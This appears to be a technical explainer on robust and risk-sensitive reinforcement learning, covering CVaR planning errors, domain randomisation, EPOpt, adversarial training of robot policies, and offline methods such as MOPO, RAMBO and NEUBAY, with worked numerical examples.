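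But the real agent must choose one option at the fork. If it does nothing, the opponent sends every episode there and the return is 0. If it takes the large gamble, the opponent sets y to 0.25 and makes every episode at the fork lose 600, for an average of 0.25 × (−600) + 0.75 × 200 = 0. If it takes the small gamble, the opponent can't push the average below 50.

In general,

max over π of min over ξ ≤ min over ξ of max over π

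Chow and colleagues assumed that the two sides were equal, but here they are 50 and 100. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. Hau and colleagues show that raising the stakes of the large gamble can make the loss from choosing it arbitrarily large, and that the failure can occur at any tail fraction between 0 and 1.

Godbout and Durand traced the error to inconsistent risk levels. The method's policy does nothing at the fork when the level is 0.5 or lower, and takes the large gamble otherwise. The method assumes that the level on arrival is 0.5. But if the agent does nothing, the episodes that reach the fork are exactly the worst half, so the level there should be 1, and the policy would have taken the large gamble.

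They prove that the predicted CVaR is correct exactly when some consistent assignment of levels exists, and too high otherwise. A policy that takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above, and does nothing below that, meets this condition. The method correctly predicts a CVaR of 50 for this policy, but rejects it in favor of another policy whose predicted CVaR of 100 is too high.

The example also shows that no single policy based only on the state and the risk level is best for every starting α. At the fork, the best option is to do nothing for α = 0.25, take the small gamble for α = 0.5 and take the large gamble for α = 0.75. If the agent takes the best option for each α, the correct risk level at the fork is 0.5 in all three cases, so such a policy would have to choose the same option each time. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each tail fraction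 of interest. Whether risk levels can always represent the best policy for one chosen α remains open.

### What the correction affects

The formula for a fixed policy is still correct, and so is the link between CVaR and bounded changes in the transition probabilities. The problem arises only when a planner uses risk levels to choose the policy. Adding the remaining budget to the state therefore doesn't guarantee the best policy against an opponent with a budget for the whole episode, so planning against such an opponent is harder than it first appeared.

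| Method | Scoring a fixed policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR with the running return in the state | Correct | Correct |
| CVaR with a risk level in the state | Correct | Can fail |
| EVaR with a risk level in the state | Original formula wrong, since corrected | Can fail |
| Percentile with a risk level in the state | Correct after small repairs | Correct after small repairs |

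The percentile criterion avoids the problem because in its formula the planner, not an opponent, chooses how to divide the risk level among the next states. This choice and the choice of policy are then both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter.

The formula for EVaR that Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed in 2022 can give the wrong value even when there are no actions to choose between. In Hau and colleagues' example, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is 0.75. The formula gives 0.33, but the true EVaR is about 0.14.

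Hau and colleagues list several papers that relied on the CVaR method, including a faster version by Stanko and Macek and work on motion planning for automated vehicles. In 2021, Rigter and colleagues extended the method to problems where the agent is still learning which model is true. After the correction, these methods can no longer be said to find the best policy, but that doesn't show that any particular policy is bad. An engineer can simulate a policy produced by one of them and compare its CVaR with the predicted value. A simulated CVaR far below the prediction would be a warning, since the method can only overestimate when its calculations are otherwise exact.

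### Learning from the worst episodes

All these planning methods need a table of states. For a robot with a neural-network policy, engineers can adjust the network directly to raise the CVaR. In 2015 Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published a way to do this from sampled episodes. The agent runs a batch of episodes, finds the return q that cuts off the worst share α, and estimates the gradient

(1/α) E[ (G − q) Σ ∇ log π(a | s) ], counting only episodes with G ≤ q

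The sum covers the actions taken in an episode. Each update makes the actions in a bad episode less likely, in proportion to how far its return fell below q. Rigter notes that such methods find a locally optimal policy, which small changes can't improve, though a very different policy might be better. The network also needs the running return as an input. Without it, training could not raise the CVaR in the two-stage job above 20.

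With α = 0.05, the method uses only 50 episodes from a batch of 1,000 for the update. If those 50 vary about as much as the full batch, the gradient's standard error is about 4.5 times as large as with all 1,000. EPOpt, a method for training across many simulators, selects episodes in much the same way.

The method also ignores successful episodes, which can stop learning altogether. Suppose a robot earns 100 if it reaches a goal and 0 otherwise, and at first it succeeds in 10% of episodes. With α = 0.05, every episode in the tail earns 0 and q is also 0, so the gradient is zero. The robot could learn from its successful episodes, but they are outside the tail. Running more episodes doesn't help, because the CVaR is 0 for every policy that succeeds 95% of the time or less.

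One way round this is to start training with α = 1, which maximises the mean, and lower α as the policy improves. The engineer can also maximise a mixture of the mean and CVaR, since the mean rises with every extra success even while the CVaR stays at 0.

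## Training a policy across many simulators

Engineers often train a walking robot's neural-network policy by trial and error in a simulator, but a policy trained in only one simulator may fail when conditions change. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9. Each policy was unstable at even slightly different masses, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward.

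The simplest remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for physical parameters such as mass and friction, and keeps them until the episode ends. The policy never receives these values, so it has to cope with all of them. An ordinary learning algorithm then raises the average return over episodes, so domain randomisation maximises the mean return over models, weighted by the engineer's choice of parameter ranges and probabilities.

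As in the ten-model example, the mean can favour a policy that does disastrously in one model. Domain randomisation helps by making one policy work in many simulators, but how cautious that policy is depends on how much weight each simulator gets in training. Suppose a robot that walks fast earns 100 on a dry floor but falls and earns nothing on ice, while a robot that walks slowly earns 60 on either. If half the training episodes have ice, walking slowly has the higher average, 60 against 50. If a tenth do, walking fast has the higher average, 90 against 60.

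*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) argues that domain randomisation often produces inefficient or cautious policies because it treats all perturbations equally. In the floor example, this happens when the engineer makes ice much more common in training than in reality. If ice is too rare in training, the policy falls on every icy floor. A policy with a memory could avoid much of this trade-off by noticing the first slip and slowing down.

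### EPOpt and the worst models

EPOpt maximises CVaR over models instead of the mean, with ε as the tail fraction. In each round of training, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws 240 models from the distribution over parameters.
2. It runs one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each model.
3. It finds the return that cuts off the worst share ε of the episodes.
4. It updates the policy using only the episodes at or below that return.

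With ε = 0.1, the algorithm learns from 24 episodes and discards 216. The update is a form of the CVaR policy gradient. It compares each return with a baseline, which estimates the expected return at that point in an episode. When Rajeswaran and colleagues left the baseline out, performance dropped quickly. Learning was also unstable when they used a small ε from the start, so they used ε = 1 for the first 100 rounds and the chosen value for the next 100.

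The algorithm does not quite match its stated aim of improving the policy in the worst models, because one episode per model isn't enough to tell a bad model from bad luck. Suppose the factory machine breaks on 20% of days in one simulator out of ten and on 2% of days in the other nine. If the policy runs the machine hard, the worst tenth of episodes are roughly those in which the machine breaks within three days. The algorithm trains on these episodes, but just over half of them reflect bad luck in the simulators with the 2% rate.

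Luck mattered little for the hopper. After training with ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns within a model was nearly the same as the model's average. In a task with more randomness, the engineer could run several episodes in each model and rank the models by their average returns, though this would take more simulation.

Xie and colleagues avoid the extra episodes by training a network to predict the return from the state, the action and the model's parameters. They draw many parameter settings, rank them by predicted return and improve the policy on the lowest-ranked fraction. The ranking then depends on estimates of expected return instead of single episodes, although errors in the network can still rank the wrong models lowest.

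*An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran, 2019) presents a method that discards fewer episodes. The method runs a few episodes, fits a polynomial that predicts return from the model's parameters, and then simulates only the models with the lowest predicted returns. It uses 24 episodes to fit the polynomial and 24 to train the policy, so each round needs 48 episodes instead of 240. Pooling neighbouring models also averages out some of the random variation in returns. On the hopper and a simulated running cheetah, the resulting policies matched or nearly matched EPOpt's published results in all but one case. The method relies on returns varying smoothly with the parameters, and a low-order polynomial could miss a narrow region where the policy fails.

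### What the hopper results show

Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They then tested the policies on a grid of parameter values. A return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, average parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
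| ε = 1 (domain randomisation) | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

Training on many models instead of one nearly doubled the mean, even with no extra weight on the bad models. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 then reduced the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. In a mixed objective that uses the 10th percentile as the tail measure, ε = 0.1 is better than ε = 1 for any λ above about 0.1.

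At ε = 0.05, the mean and the 10th percentile were lower than at ε = 0.1, and the 5th percentile was only 44 points higher. The 90th percentile at ε = 0.05 (3083) was below the 25th percentile at ε = 0.1 (3223). The policy may have learned a slower and safer gait, or it may have learned less because each update used only 12 episodes. Running 480 episodes per round would help distinguish these explanations, because each update would then use 24 episodes, as at ε = 0.1.

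The table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. The policy trained with ε = 0.5 was worse than the one trained with ε = 1 on both the mean and the 10th percentile, which suggests that differences of 100 or 150 points may be noise. The 5% fall in the mean at ε = 0.1 is about that size, but the gain of nearly 1,500 points at the 10th percentile is much larger. These are early results on one simulated robot, so they don't show that 0.1 is a good value for other tasks.

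### Missing parameters and a wrong starting distribution

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested the policy on changes in a parameter that had been fixed during training. They kept the torso mass at 6 in every training model, varied the other three parameters, and then tested the policy at different masses. It still worked over a broad range, although a narrower one than when training had included different masses. Learning to cope with changes in friction and damping seems to have helped with changes in mass. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because mass is the same kind of parameter as the others, and a loose cable or a delayed signal could affect the robot quite differently.

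In another experiment, the target hopper was itself a simulation, with a mass and friction that the initial distribution made very unlikely. After each episode on the target, the computer drew candidate parameter settings p and weighted them by Bayes' rule:

weight of p ∝ Pr(episode | p) × prior(p) / sampling(p)

Here sampling(p) is the probability of drawing the candidate. Rajeswaran and colleagues drew candidates evenly across the range because draws from the prior would rarely have come near the target. They then fitted a new distribution to the weighted candidates and trained the policy again.

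The policy scored above 2,500 after five episodes on the target and performed well after 11, while training from scratch on the target took more than 20,000. The 11 episodes don't include the many thousands run in the other simulators, so the method saves only target data, which would be the more expensive data to collect if the target were a real robot. The method also becomes slow when the simulator has many parameters, because it needs enough candidates to cover every combination.

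### Training against an adversary

Random draws may rarely produce the disturbance that a policy handles worst. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second neural network to find that disturbance. This adversary applies forces to the robot, for example to the hopper's foot and torso, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between updating the adversary to lower the robot's return, with the robot's policy fixed, and updating the policy to raise it, with the adversary fixed.

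The goal is the policy with the best worst-case return, but alternating updates to the policy and the adversary may never reach it. Suppose a robot can brace on its left or right side, and earns 100 if the push comes from the braced side and 0 otherwise. If the robot braces left, the adversary learns to push from the right. The robot then learns to brace right, and the adversary switches to the left. Whenever training stops, the robot's policy earns 0 against the next adversary, while choosing a side at random would earn 50 on average against any adversary.

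An adversary can also settle on one setting too early. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) tested an adversary that could choose the mass of a pendulum. The adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never changed it, so the policy learned to handle that mass and performed poorly at others.

If the adversary is too strong, the policy becomes over-cautious, or learns nothing because no action earns any reward. In most tasks the adversary can also change its force at every step, like the opponent in a rectangular robust MDP, so the policy is partly guarding against combinations of disturbances that a fixed modelling error could never cause. In tests of parameter errors, Curi and colleagues remove this extra caution by making the adversary choose one value without seeing the state.

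Later methods try to make the game easier to learn. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, describe several, including adding random noise to the updates, increasing the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule, and starting with an adversary that acts partly at random. UACER itself gives both players several critics, which are networks that estimate future return. It combines their estimates as

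Q = mean of the critics + β × standard deviation of the critics

The coefficient β falls from 1 to nearly 0 during training. Early on, the policy favours actions on which the critics disagree, so it explores more. Later it relies on the average of their estimates, which is less noisy than any single one.

Wu and colleagues tested the final policies by freezing each one and training a new adversary against it. The results are averages over five training runs on simulated robots.

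| Task | RARL | QARL (adversary starts partly random) | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 107 | 111 | 335 |
| Walker | 258 | 254 | 342 |
| Hopper | 14 | 9 | 97 |
| Cheetah | 268 | 293 | 313 |

UACER had the highest average on all four tasks, but its lead over QARL on the cheetah task was smaller than the reported spread of either result.

Their stability measurements cast some doubt on the usual explanation. Without an adversary, performance dropped by an average of 61% between successive tests on the cart and pole and 33% on the hopper. With RARL, the drops were 56% and 30%. The adversary therefore didn't make training less stable on these two tasks, and it made training only slightly less stable on the other two. UACER reduced the drops to 17% and 28%, but part of that improvement may come from better value estimates that would also help without an adversary.

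### Reweighting models instead of attacking the robot

Kim and Sreenath argue that a trained adversary can leave blind spots, since nothing ensures that it finds the worst case. Their method, RAPO, calculates how bad the next state could be instead. If V is the value of the next state and an opponent may change the probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most d, the worst average is

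max over η of { −(1/η) ln E[exp(−ηV)] − d/η }

This is the formula for EVaR with d = ln(1/α), applied to one step instead of the whole return. Suppose four equally likely next states have values 10, 10, 10 and 2, so their average is 8. With d = 0.2, the opponent can raise the probability of the bad state from 25% to about 55%, which lowers the average to 5.6. To make the bad state certain and lower the average to 2, the opponent would need d to be at least ln 4, or about 1.4.

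Finding the best η for every step would be slow, so RAPO trains a network to predict it from the state and action. Small prediction errors have little effect because the error in the result is proportional to the square of the error in η.

A second part of RAPO changes how often each model appears in training. It gives model k a weight proportional to

prior weight × exp(−βJₖ)

where Jₖ is the policy's return in that model and a larger β means more caution. For policy B in the ten-model example, β = 0.02 gives a weight of 24% to the worst model, 11% to the second worst and 8% to each of the rest. EPOpt with ε = 0.2 would use only the worst two. Keeping all ten lets the policy go on learning from its successes, which helps with the problem of a robot that fails in nearly every bad episode.

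Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO outperforms other robust methods and keeps its performance in the training conditions. They also claim that its protection extends beyond the sampled models, but this needs qualifying because many simulators are deterministic. Each model then gives only one next state for a given action. RAPO gets its alternatives by sampling the ensemble, and changing their probabilities can't produce a next state that no model predicts.

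Derman and colleagues' soft-robust actor-critic is milder still. The agent acts in the nominal model, but the learning algorithm replaces the value of the next state with an average over all the models:

r + γ Σ p̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where p̄ is the average of the models' transition probabilities. The robust version of the algorithm uses the lowest value over the models instead.

On a pole-balancing task with five pole lengths in the set, ordinary training did best near the nominal length and got worse at the extremes. Robust training gave steady but lower returns near the nominal length, and soft-robust training fell in between. The pattern was similar for swinging up a pendulum of uncertain mass. Because returns on that task varied widely between episodes, Derman and colleagues reported the best average over 200 episodes, which leaves out the worst episodes and so makes the comparison of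 robustness less informative.

### Learning a model and a robust policy together

The methods so far need a simulator whose parameters roughly describe the real system. Curi and colleagues' method, RH-UCRL, instead learns a model from the system itself and estimates how wrong the model might be at each state and action. It then chooses one policy for the robot and one for an adversary. The robot's policy is the one with the best worst-case return, assuming that the system behaves as favourably to the robot as the data allow. The adversary's policy is the one that does the most damage if the system behaves as unfavourably to the robot as the data allow.

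The optimism makes the robot try actions that it has little data on. A version that didn't explore never managed to swing up a pendulum. The pessimism makes the adversary explore too, so the training data include the disturbances that might be worst. When training ends, the method returns the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate.

Curi and colleagues prove that the average gap between these policies and the best robust policy shrinks to zero as the number of episodes grows, under conditions that include accurate error estimates. The bound contains a factor Cᴴ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and C is greater than 1. With C = 2 and 50 steps, this factor is about 10¹⁵, so the bound is of little use for estimating how much data a long task needs.

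In simulation, RH-UCRL had clearly better worst-case returns than RARL and was the only method that learned to keep an inverted pendulum upright against its worst adversary. It trained for 200 episodes, while RARL, EPOpt and domain randomisation had 1,000. EPOpt used 240 episodes per round in its own experiments, so 1,000 episodes would allow it only about four rounds. The comparison shows that RH-UCRL needs less data, but not which method would be best after full training.

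This saving requires running the adversary's policy on the real system during training. For a car's brakes, Curi and colleagues suggest changing the road surface, which is possible on a test track. It is harder to justify pushing an expensive robot in whatever way is most likely to make it fall.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing the training ranges by hand takes many attempts. In 2019 OpenAI published a method called automatic domain randomisation, which starts with every parameter at its nominal value. In some episodes, the method sets one parameter to the edge of its current range. It widens the range if the policy does well there and narrows it if the policy does badly, so training gets harder only as the policy improves.

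Widening each range as the policy improves makes training easier but doesn't show what conditions the robot will face. The friction range may widen far beyond plausible values because the policy handles friction easily, while the delay range stays too narrow to include delays the robot will encounter. An engineer still needs to check whether the final ranges cover the conditions where the robot will work.

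### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, by Yarden As and colleagues, uses the randomised simulators for safety. The robot earns reward for its task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, such as moving a joint too far, and training has to keep the expected cost within a budget. According to Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, SPiDR compares the next states that differently randomised simulators predict and penalises the policy where they disagree. In outline,

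training cost = simulated cost + penalty × disagreement

When a wheeled robot approaches a wall at low speed, simulators with different friction values might predict stopping points within a centimetre of each other. At high speed, the predictions might spread over half a metre, so braking late incurs a large penalty even if the average simulator predicts no collision. The method needs no adversary and works with ordinary training algorithms.

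In Chen and colleagues' simulated drawer-opening task, SPiDR kept joint movements within budget in 84% of episodes, while a policy trained with domain randomisation did the task equally well but never stayed within budget.

Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect measure of danger. If the robot is skidding in an empty field, the simulators' predictions of where it will stop may differ widely although nothing is at risk, so a penalty on disagreement can make the robot too cautious. If all the simulators leave out the same fault, their predictions may agree but be wrong, and the penalty then gives no protection.

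### From simulators to physical robots

The results so far come mostly from simulated robots, where the "real" system is another setting of the same software. One of the clearest physical tests is OpenAI's 2018 experiment with a five-fingered robot hand. A policy trained entirely in simulation had to turn a block to one target position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long to reach a target or reached 50 targets in a row.

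The policy trained with all the randomisation reached a median of 13 targets on the physical hand. The median was 0 without any randomisation, and 2 when the engineers fixed the physical parameters but kept the other kinds of randomisation. Even the policy trained with all the randomisation did much worse on the hand than in simulation, averaging about 43 targets in simulation and 19 on the hand. Results also varied widely between trials, so a typical result is a poor guide to how soon the hand might drop the block.

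The following year, OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation to train the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, while a separate program worked out the moves. It succeeded in 60% of trials when the cube needed 15 face rotations and in 20% when it needed 26, the hardest case. These were impressive results for a policy trained in simulation, but a robot that fails 80% of the time on the hardest case would be of little use in a factory.

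More recent work combines randomisation with other methods. Chen and colleagues list models of motors and signal delays, adaptation while the robot runs, and control of whole humanoid bodies. As and colleagues report that SPiDR met its safety limits on two physical robots. Chen and colleagues also observe that many approaches are specific to one task and one kind of mismatch between simulator and robot. Success with a hand or a walking robot is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work elsewhere.

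### Choosing the ranges and ε

The engineer can start by taking measurements on the real robot. Weighing its parts and timing its signals may replace wide guesses about mass and delay with narrow ranges. The simulators should vary sensors and cameras as well as mechanical parameters. When Chen and colleagues disturbed a simulated robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, the policy kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

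To check whether the ranges are too wide, the engineer can train a few specialist policies, each in one fixed simulator, and compare them with the general policy in the same simulators. The difference in performance estimates the general policy's regret. If it is small in all of them, the wide ranges do little harm to performance, as in Rajeswaran and colleagues' test with different torso masses. If the general policy does much worse than the specialists in ordinary conditions, extreme simulators may be taking up too much of its training. The engineer can then narrow one range at a time to find which parameter is responsible.

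If the ranges are too narrow, the policy does well inside them and fails just outside. The engineer can test the policy at increasing values of friction, mass and delay until it fails, then ask whether the real robot could encounter those values. A failure at 5% above the normal load matters, unlike one at twice the maximum possible load.

The opponent can raise any model's weight by a factor of at most 1/ε, which gives a starting point for choosing ε. An engineer who trusts the weights to within a factor of two could use ε = 0.5. ε must also be large enough to leave enough episodes for each update after the rest are discarded.

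Training with several values of ε and plotting the mean return against a tail measure can help in choosing ε. If ε is too large, the mean is high but the tail lies far below it. If ε is too small, the mean falls and the tail does not improve, or the policy never starts to learn. The final comparison should use models that were not used for training or for choosing ε.

The engineer should base the adversary's maximum force on the pushes the robot could really meet, and increase the force gradually during training. A return that stays near zero suggests the adversary is too strong or its strength grew too quickly. If the policy does well against the adversary it trained with but fails against a newly trained one, it has learned to beat that particular opponent. This problem may not show until after training.

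The first trials on the physical robot provide another check on the simulators. A single return below the simulators' 10th percentile is weak evidence of a problem, because it would happen a tenth of the time even if the simulators were right. Repeating the trial on the same robot may not add much, since its mass and friction stay the same. A return lower than those from all 240 fresh simulators is stronger evidence, because it would have only the 0.4% chance calculated earlier if the simulators were right. The engineer should then look for something that the simulators leave out.

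## Training a policy from recorded data alone

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, with no further trials. A hospital, for example, could use its records of past treatments. It can't try treatments on patients at random to see which ones work, and it may have no simulator good enough to practise in.

Suppose the factory operator has records of 1,000 days of gentle running and five days of hard running, none with a breakdown. In a model fitted to these records, hard running has a breakdown rate of zero and a value of 100, so a planner that relies on the model runs the machine hard. But if the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no breakdowns in five days, and hard running would be worth only 35.7. This is another case of model exploitation. An agent that could practise on the real machine would soon discover the mistake,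 but an offline agent discovers it only after deployment.

More records don't help if they leave out the action whose outcome is uncertain. In an example from Chenreddy and Delage's *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cautious operator replaces worn machines early, so the records contain almost nothing about old machines.

The safest response is to keep the new policy close to the recorded actions. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the agent may need to do something new, because the records often come from a mediocre policy or a different task. MOPO and the other methods below differ in how they handle actions that the records barely cover.

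### Penalising uncertain predictions

MOPO allows the policy to leave the recorded data but lowers its reward for doing so:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit an ensemble of networks to the records. Each network predicts the next state and reward, with a standard deviation for its prediction.
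2. Start from a recorded state and simulate a few steps with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network at each step.
3. Subtract the penalty from each simulated reward.
4. Update the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, then return to step 2.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that methods of this type usually measure uncertainty by how much the networks in the ensemble disagree. MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. If all the networks predict the same very noisy outcome, MOPO's penalty is large but a penalty on disagreement is zero. Yu and colleagues found that the two penalties did about equally well on two standard tasks, but MOPO's did better on two tasks that required new behaviour. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes other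 measures that later work has tried. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) presents a version for physical robots that penalises epistemic uncertainty.

With a large enough penalty, the penalised return can never exceed the policy's true return. The difference between a policy's return in the model and in reality is

γ Σ [ average true value of the model's next states − average true value of the real next states ]

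where the sum runs over the states and actions in a simulated episode, with later ones discounted. Suppose the model puts the breakdown rate at 2% and the true rate is 20%. The true value of a working machine under hard running is 35.7, so the model overestimates each day by 0.9 × 0.18 × 35.7 = 5.8. Subtracting 5.8 from the daily reward of 10 gives a return in the model of 4.2/0.118 = 35.7, which is exactly right.

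The operator can't calculate this penalty without knowing the true value. Yu and colleagues replace the true value with the largest possible one, which is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 for the machine, so the daily penalty becomes 0.9 × 0.18 × 100 = 16.2. The resulting lower bound is valid but useless, because running hard now appears to lose money every day. In practice, engineers tune λ instead. The guarantee also requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate doesn't ensure this.

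The clearest test of MOPO used records of a simulated cheetah running, with rewards changed so that the cheetah had to jump. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 on the new task. MOPO averaged 4,017, while the same method without the penalty averaged −981 and varied widely between training runs. On one of the standard running tasks, removing the penalty barely changed the average score. The penalty seems to matter most when the policy has to go beyond the behavior in the data. But it can't make up for missing data. With records of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, MOPO learned to run at angles of 30° and 45° but failed at 60° and 90°.

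### Training the model to be pessimistic

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid estimating uncertainty. Their method, RAMBO, treats the problem as a robust MDP in which the opponent must keep the model close to the records. Training alternates between improving the policy and changing the model to minimise

λ V − average log-probability of the recorded transitions

where V is the policy's value in the model. The second term keeps the model accurate where there are records. Elsewhere, little opposes the first term, so the model learns to predict bad outcomes. Each update makes a simulated next state less likely if it is better than expected, just as an ordinary policy update makes a bad action less likely.

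The balance depends on an action's share of the records as well as the amount of evidence about it. Suppose the records include 100 days of hard running with two breakdowns, and λ is 0.0003. If these days make up half of the records, the loss is lowest at a breakdown rate of about 3%, and running hard is worth 79. If the operator adds 19,800 days of gentle running, the loss is lowest at a rate of about 48%, and running hard is worth only 19, even though the evidence about hard running is the same. The operator can correct for this by making λ inversely proportional to the number of records.

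Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On 12 datasets of walking, hopping and running, RAMBO averaged 69, compared with 58 without adversarial training. On some datasets, though, it did best without adversarial training. On six maze tasks, RAMBO averaged only 11, while the best method that doesn't learn a model averaged 63.

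Comparisons between these methods are less reliable than they look. In Rigter and colleagues' results, MOPO averages 34 on the 12 datasets, half of RAMBO's score. In a 2026 comparison on the same datasets, MOPO averages 70 and RAMBO 69. Better tuning of MOPO may explain the change. VIPO has the highest average in the newer comparison, 84, so neither MOPO nor RAMBO is still among the leaders.

### One risk measure for both kinds of uncertainty

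MOPO and RAMBO maximise an average return after adding pessimism about the model. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) introduces 1R2R, which instead uses a single risk measure, such as CVaR, to guard against both model error and bad luck. In outline, it draws possible next states from all the networks in the ensemble and gives more weight to those with low values. The draws are spread out, and the worst ones are bad, if the networks disagree or if they agree that the outcome is largely a matter of chance. In his thesis, Rigter presents this method as a way to stop the policy from exploiting the model where there are few records.

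Suppose one action leads to a value of 0 or 100 with equal probability, and every network predicts this correctly. For another action, half the networks predict 0 with certainty and the other half predict 100 with certainty. The pooled predictions are the same for both actions, so with α = 0.5 both have a CVaR of 0. A penalty on disagreement would lower the score of only the second action.

Treating the two actions alike suits a policy that will run only once, but it is too cautious for a large fleet, where random variation in the first action's results averages out. The measure also applies at every step, so bad outcomes can accumulate as they do with a rectangular opponent.

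### Uncertainty sets over value estimates

Some methods learn values from the records without simulating anything. SAC-N trains N networks, called critics, to estimate the value of each action in a state, and uses the lowest estimate for each action. Chenreddy and Delage's method, ERSAC, replaces this minimum with an uncertainty set over the values of all the actions together.

Suppose one critic assigns values of 10 and 2 to actions a and b, and another assigns them 2 and 10. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability has an average value of 6 under either critic. SAC-N uses the lower value for each action, so it gives the policy a value of 2 instead of 6. A rectangular opponent causes the same problem by combining pieces of different models.

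ERSAC can use any of three sets:

- A box allows each action's value to vary separately between its lowest and highest estimates, which reproduces SAC-N.
- A convex hull contains only the critics' estimates and mixtures of them, which gives the policy above a value of 6.
- An ellipsoid uses the average of the estimates and how they vary together. The policy's score is its average value minus a multiple of the standard deviation of that value across critics.

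In the experiments with little data, an ellipsoid that covered 90% of the critics did better than one that covered all of them, probably because it ignored outliers. Chenreddy and Delage also tried replacing the group of critics with a single network that produces the ellipsoid directly, and it did about as well with much less computing.

The gains were largest on small datasets. With 1,000 recorded steps of a simulated moon landing, the 90% ellipsoid scored 97 and SAC-N scored 69. With 100,000 steps, they scored 104 and 98. Pessimism did not always prevent the learned policy from doing worse than the policies that produced the records. On the machine replacement task with the fewest records, those earlier policies scored 93, while the ellipsoid scored 90 and SAC-N 84. The same happened on a pole-balancing task with 1,000 steps.

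### A policy that learns which model is true

The Bayesian alternative is to maximise the mean return over the plausible models, using a policy whose actions depend on what has happened so far. Such a policy can try an action whose outcome is uncertain and adjust to the result, whereas the methods above usually discourage such actions.

Suppose the operator can repair a broken machine overnight for 40, and again thinks that breakdown rates of 2% and 20% are equally likely. Running gently is still worth 60. Always running hard is worth 92 at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one, an average of 56. A policy that runs hard until the first breakdown and gently from then on is worth 87.1 at the lower rate and 45.7 at the higher one, an average of 66.4. This beats both fixed policies on average, although its worst case is about 14 lower than that of running gently.

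The formal version of this problem is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes the current belief b about the models. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′) ]

where P_b is the average of the models' transition probabilities under belief b, and b′ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken the new observation into account. In the machine example, each day of hard running without a breakdown multiplies the odds in favour of the 2% rate by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, and each breakdown divides them by 10.

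The best policy therefore sometimes continues hard running after the first breakdown. After 12 good days, the odds are about 11 to one in favour of the lower breakdown rate, and a single breakdown returns them to roughly even. Hard running was worth trying at even odds at the start, so the operator should continue.

Exact planning is impractical for most problems because there are too many possible beliefs. Engineers can instead train a network with memory on many simulated episodes, each using one model throughout. The network can learn to recognise the current model from its history.

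### NEUBAY and long simulated episodes

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". The paper first illustrates it with a choice between two slot machines over 100 pulls. The first machine pays out half the time. The second machine's payout rate is unknown because the records cover only the first.

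The networks in the ensemble agreed closely about the first arm and disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent always pulled the first arm, even when the second was much better. Without a penalty, it tried the second arm briefly and then settled on whichever arm was better.

Trying the second arm can be worthwhile. Suppose the agent pulls it ten times and keeps using it only if it pays out more than five times. If the second arm pays out 20% of the time, the agent wins about 47 times in 100 pulls, compared with 50 if it pulled only the first arm. If the second arm pays out 80% of the time, the agent wins about 79 times.

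Extending this to robots is difficult because, without pessimism, the agent tends to overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the records. Ni and colleagues' solution is to simulate for much longer than usual. The agent learns the value of an action from a simulated episode of H steps by calculating

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ Q

where Q is its current estimate of everything that happens after the last simulated step. If Q is too high, the error feeds into the new estimate and then into later ones. A longer simulation reduces the effect. With γ = 0.99, an error of 50 in Q adds about 48 to the result after five steps but only about 2 after 300.

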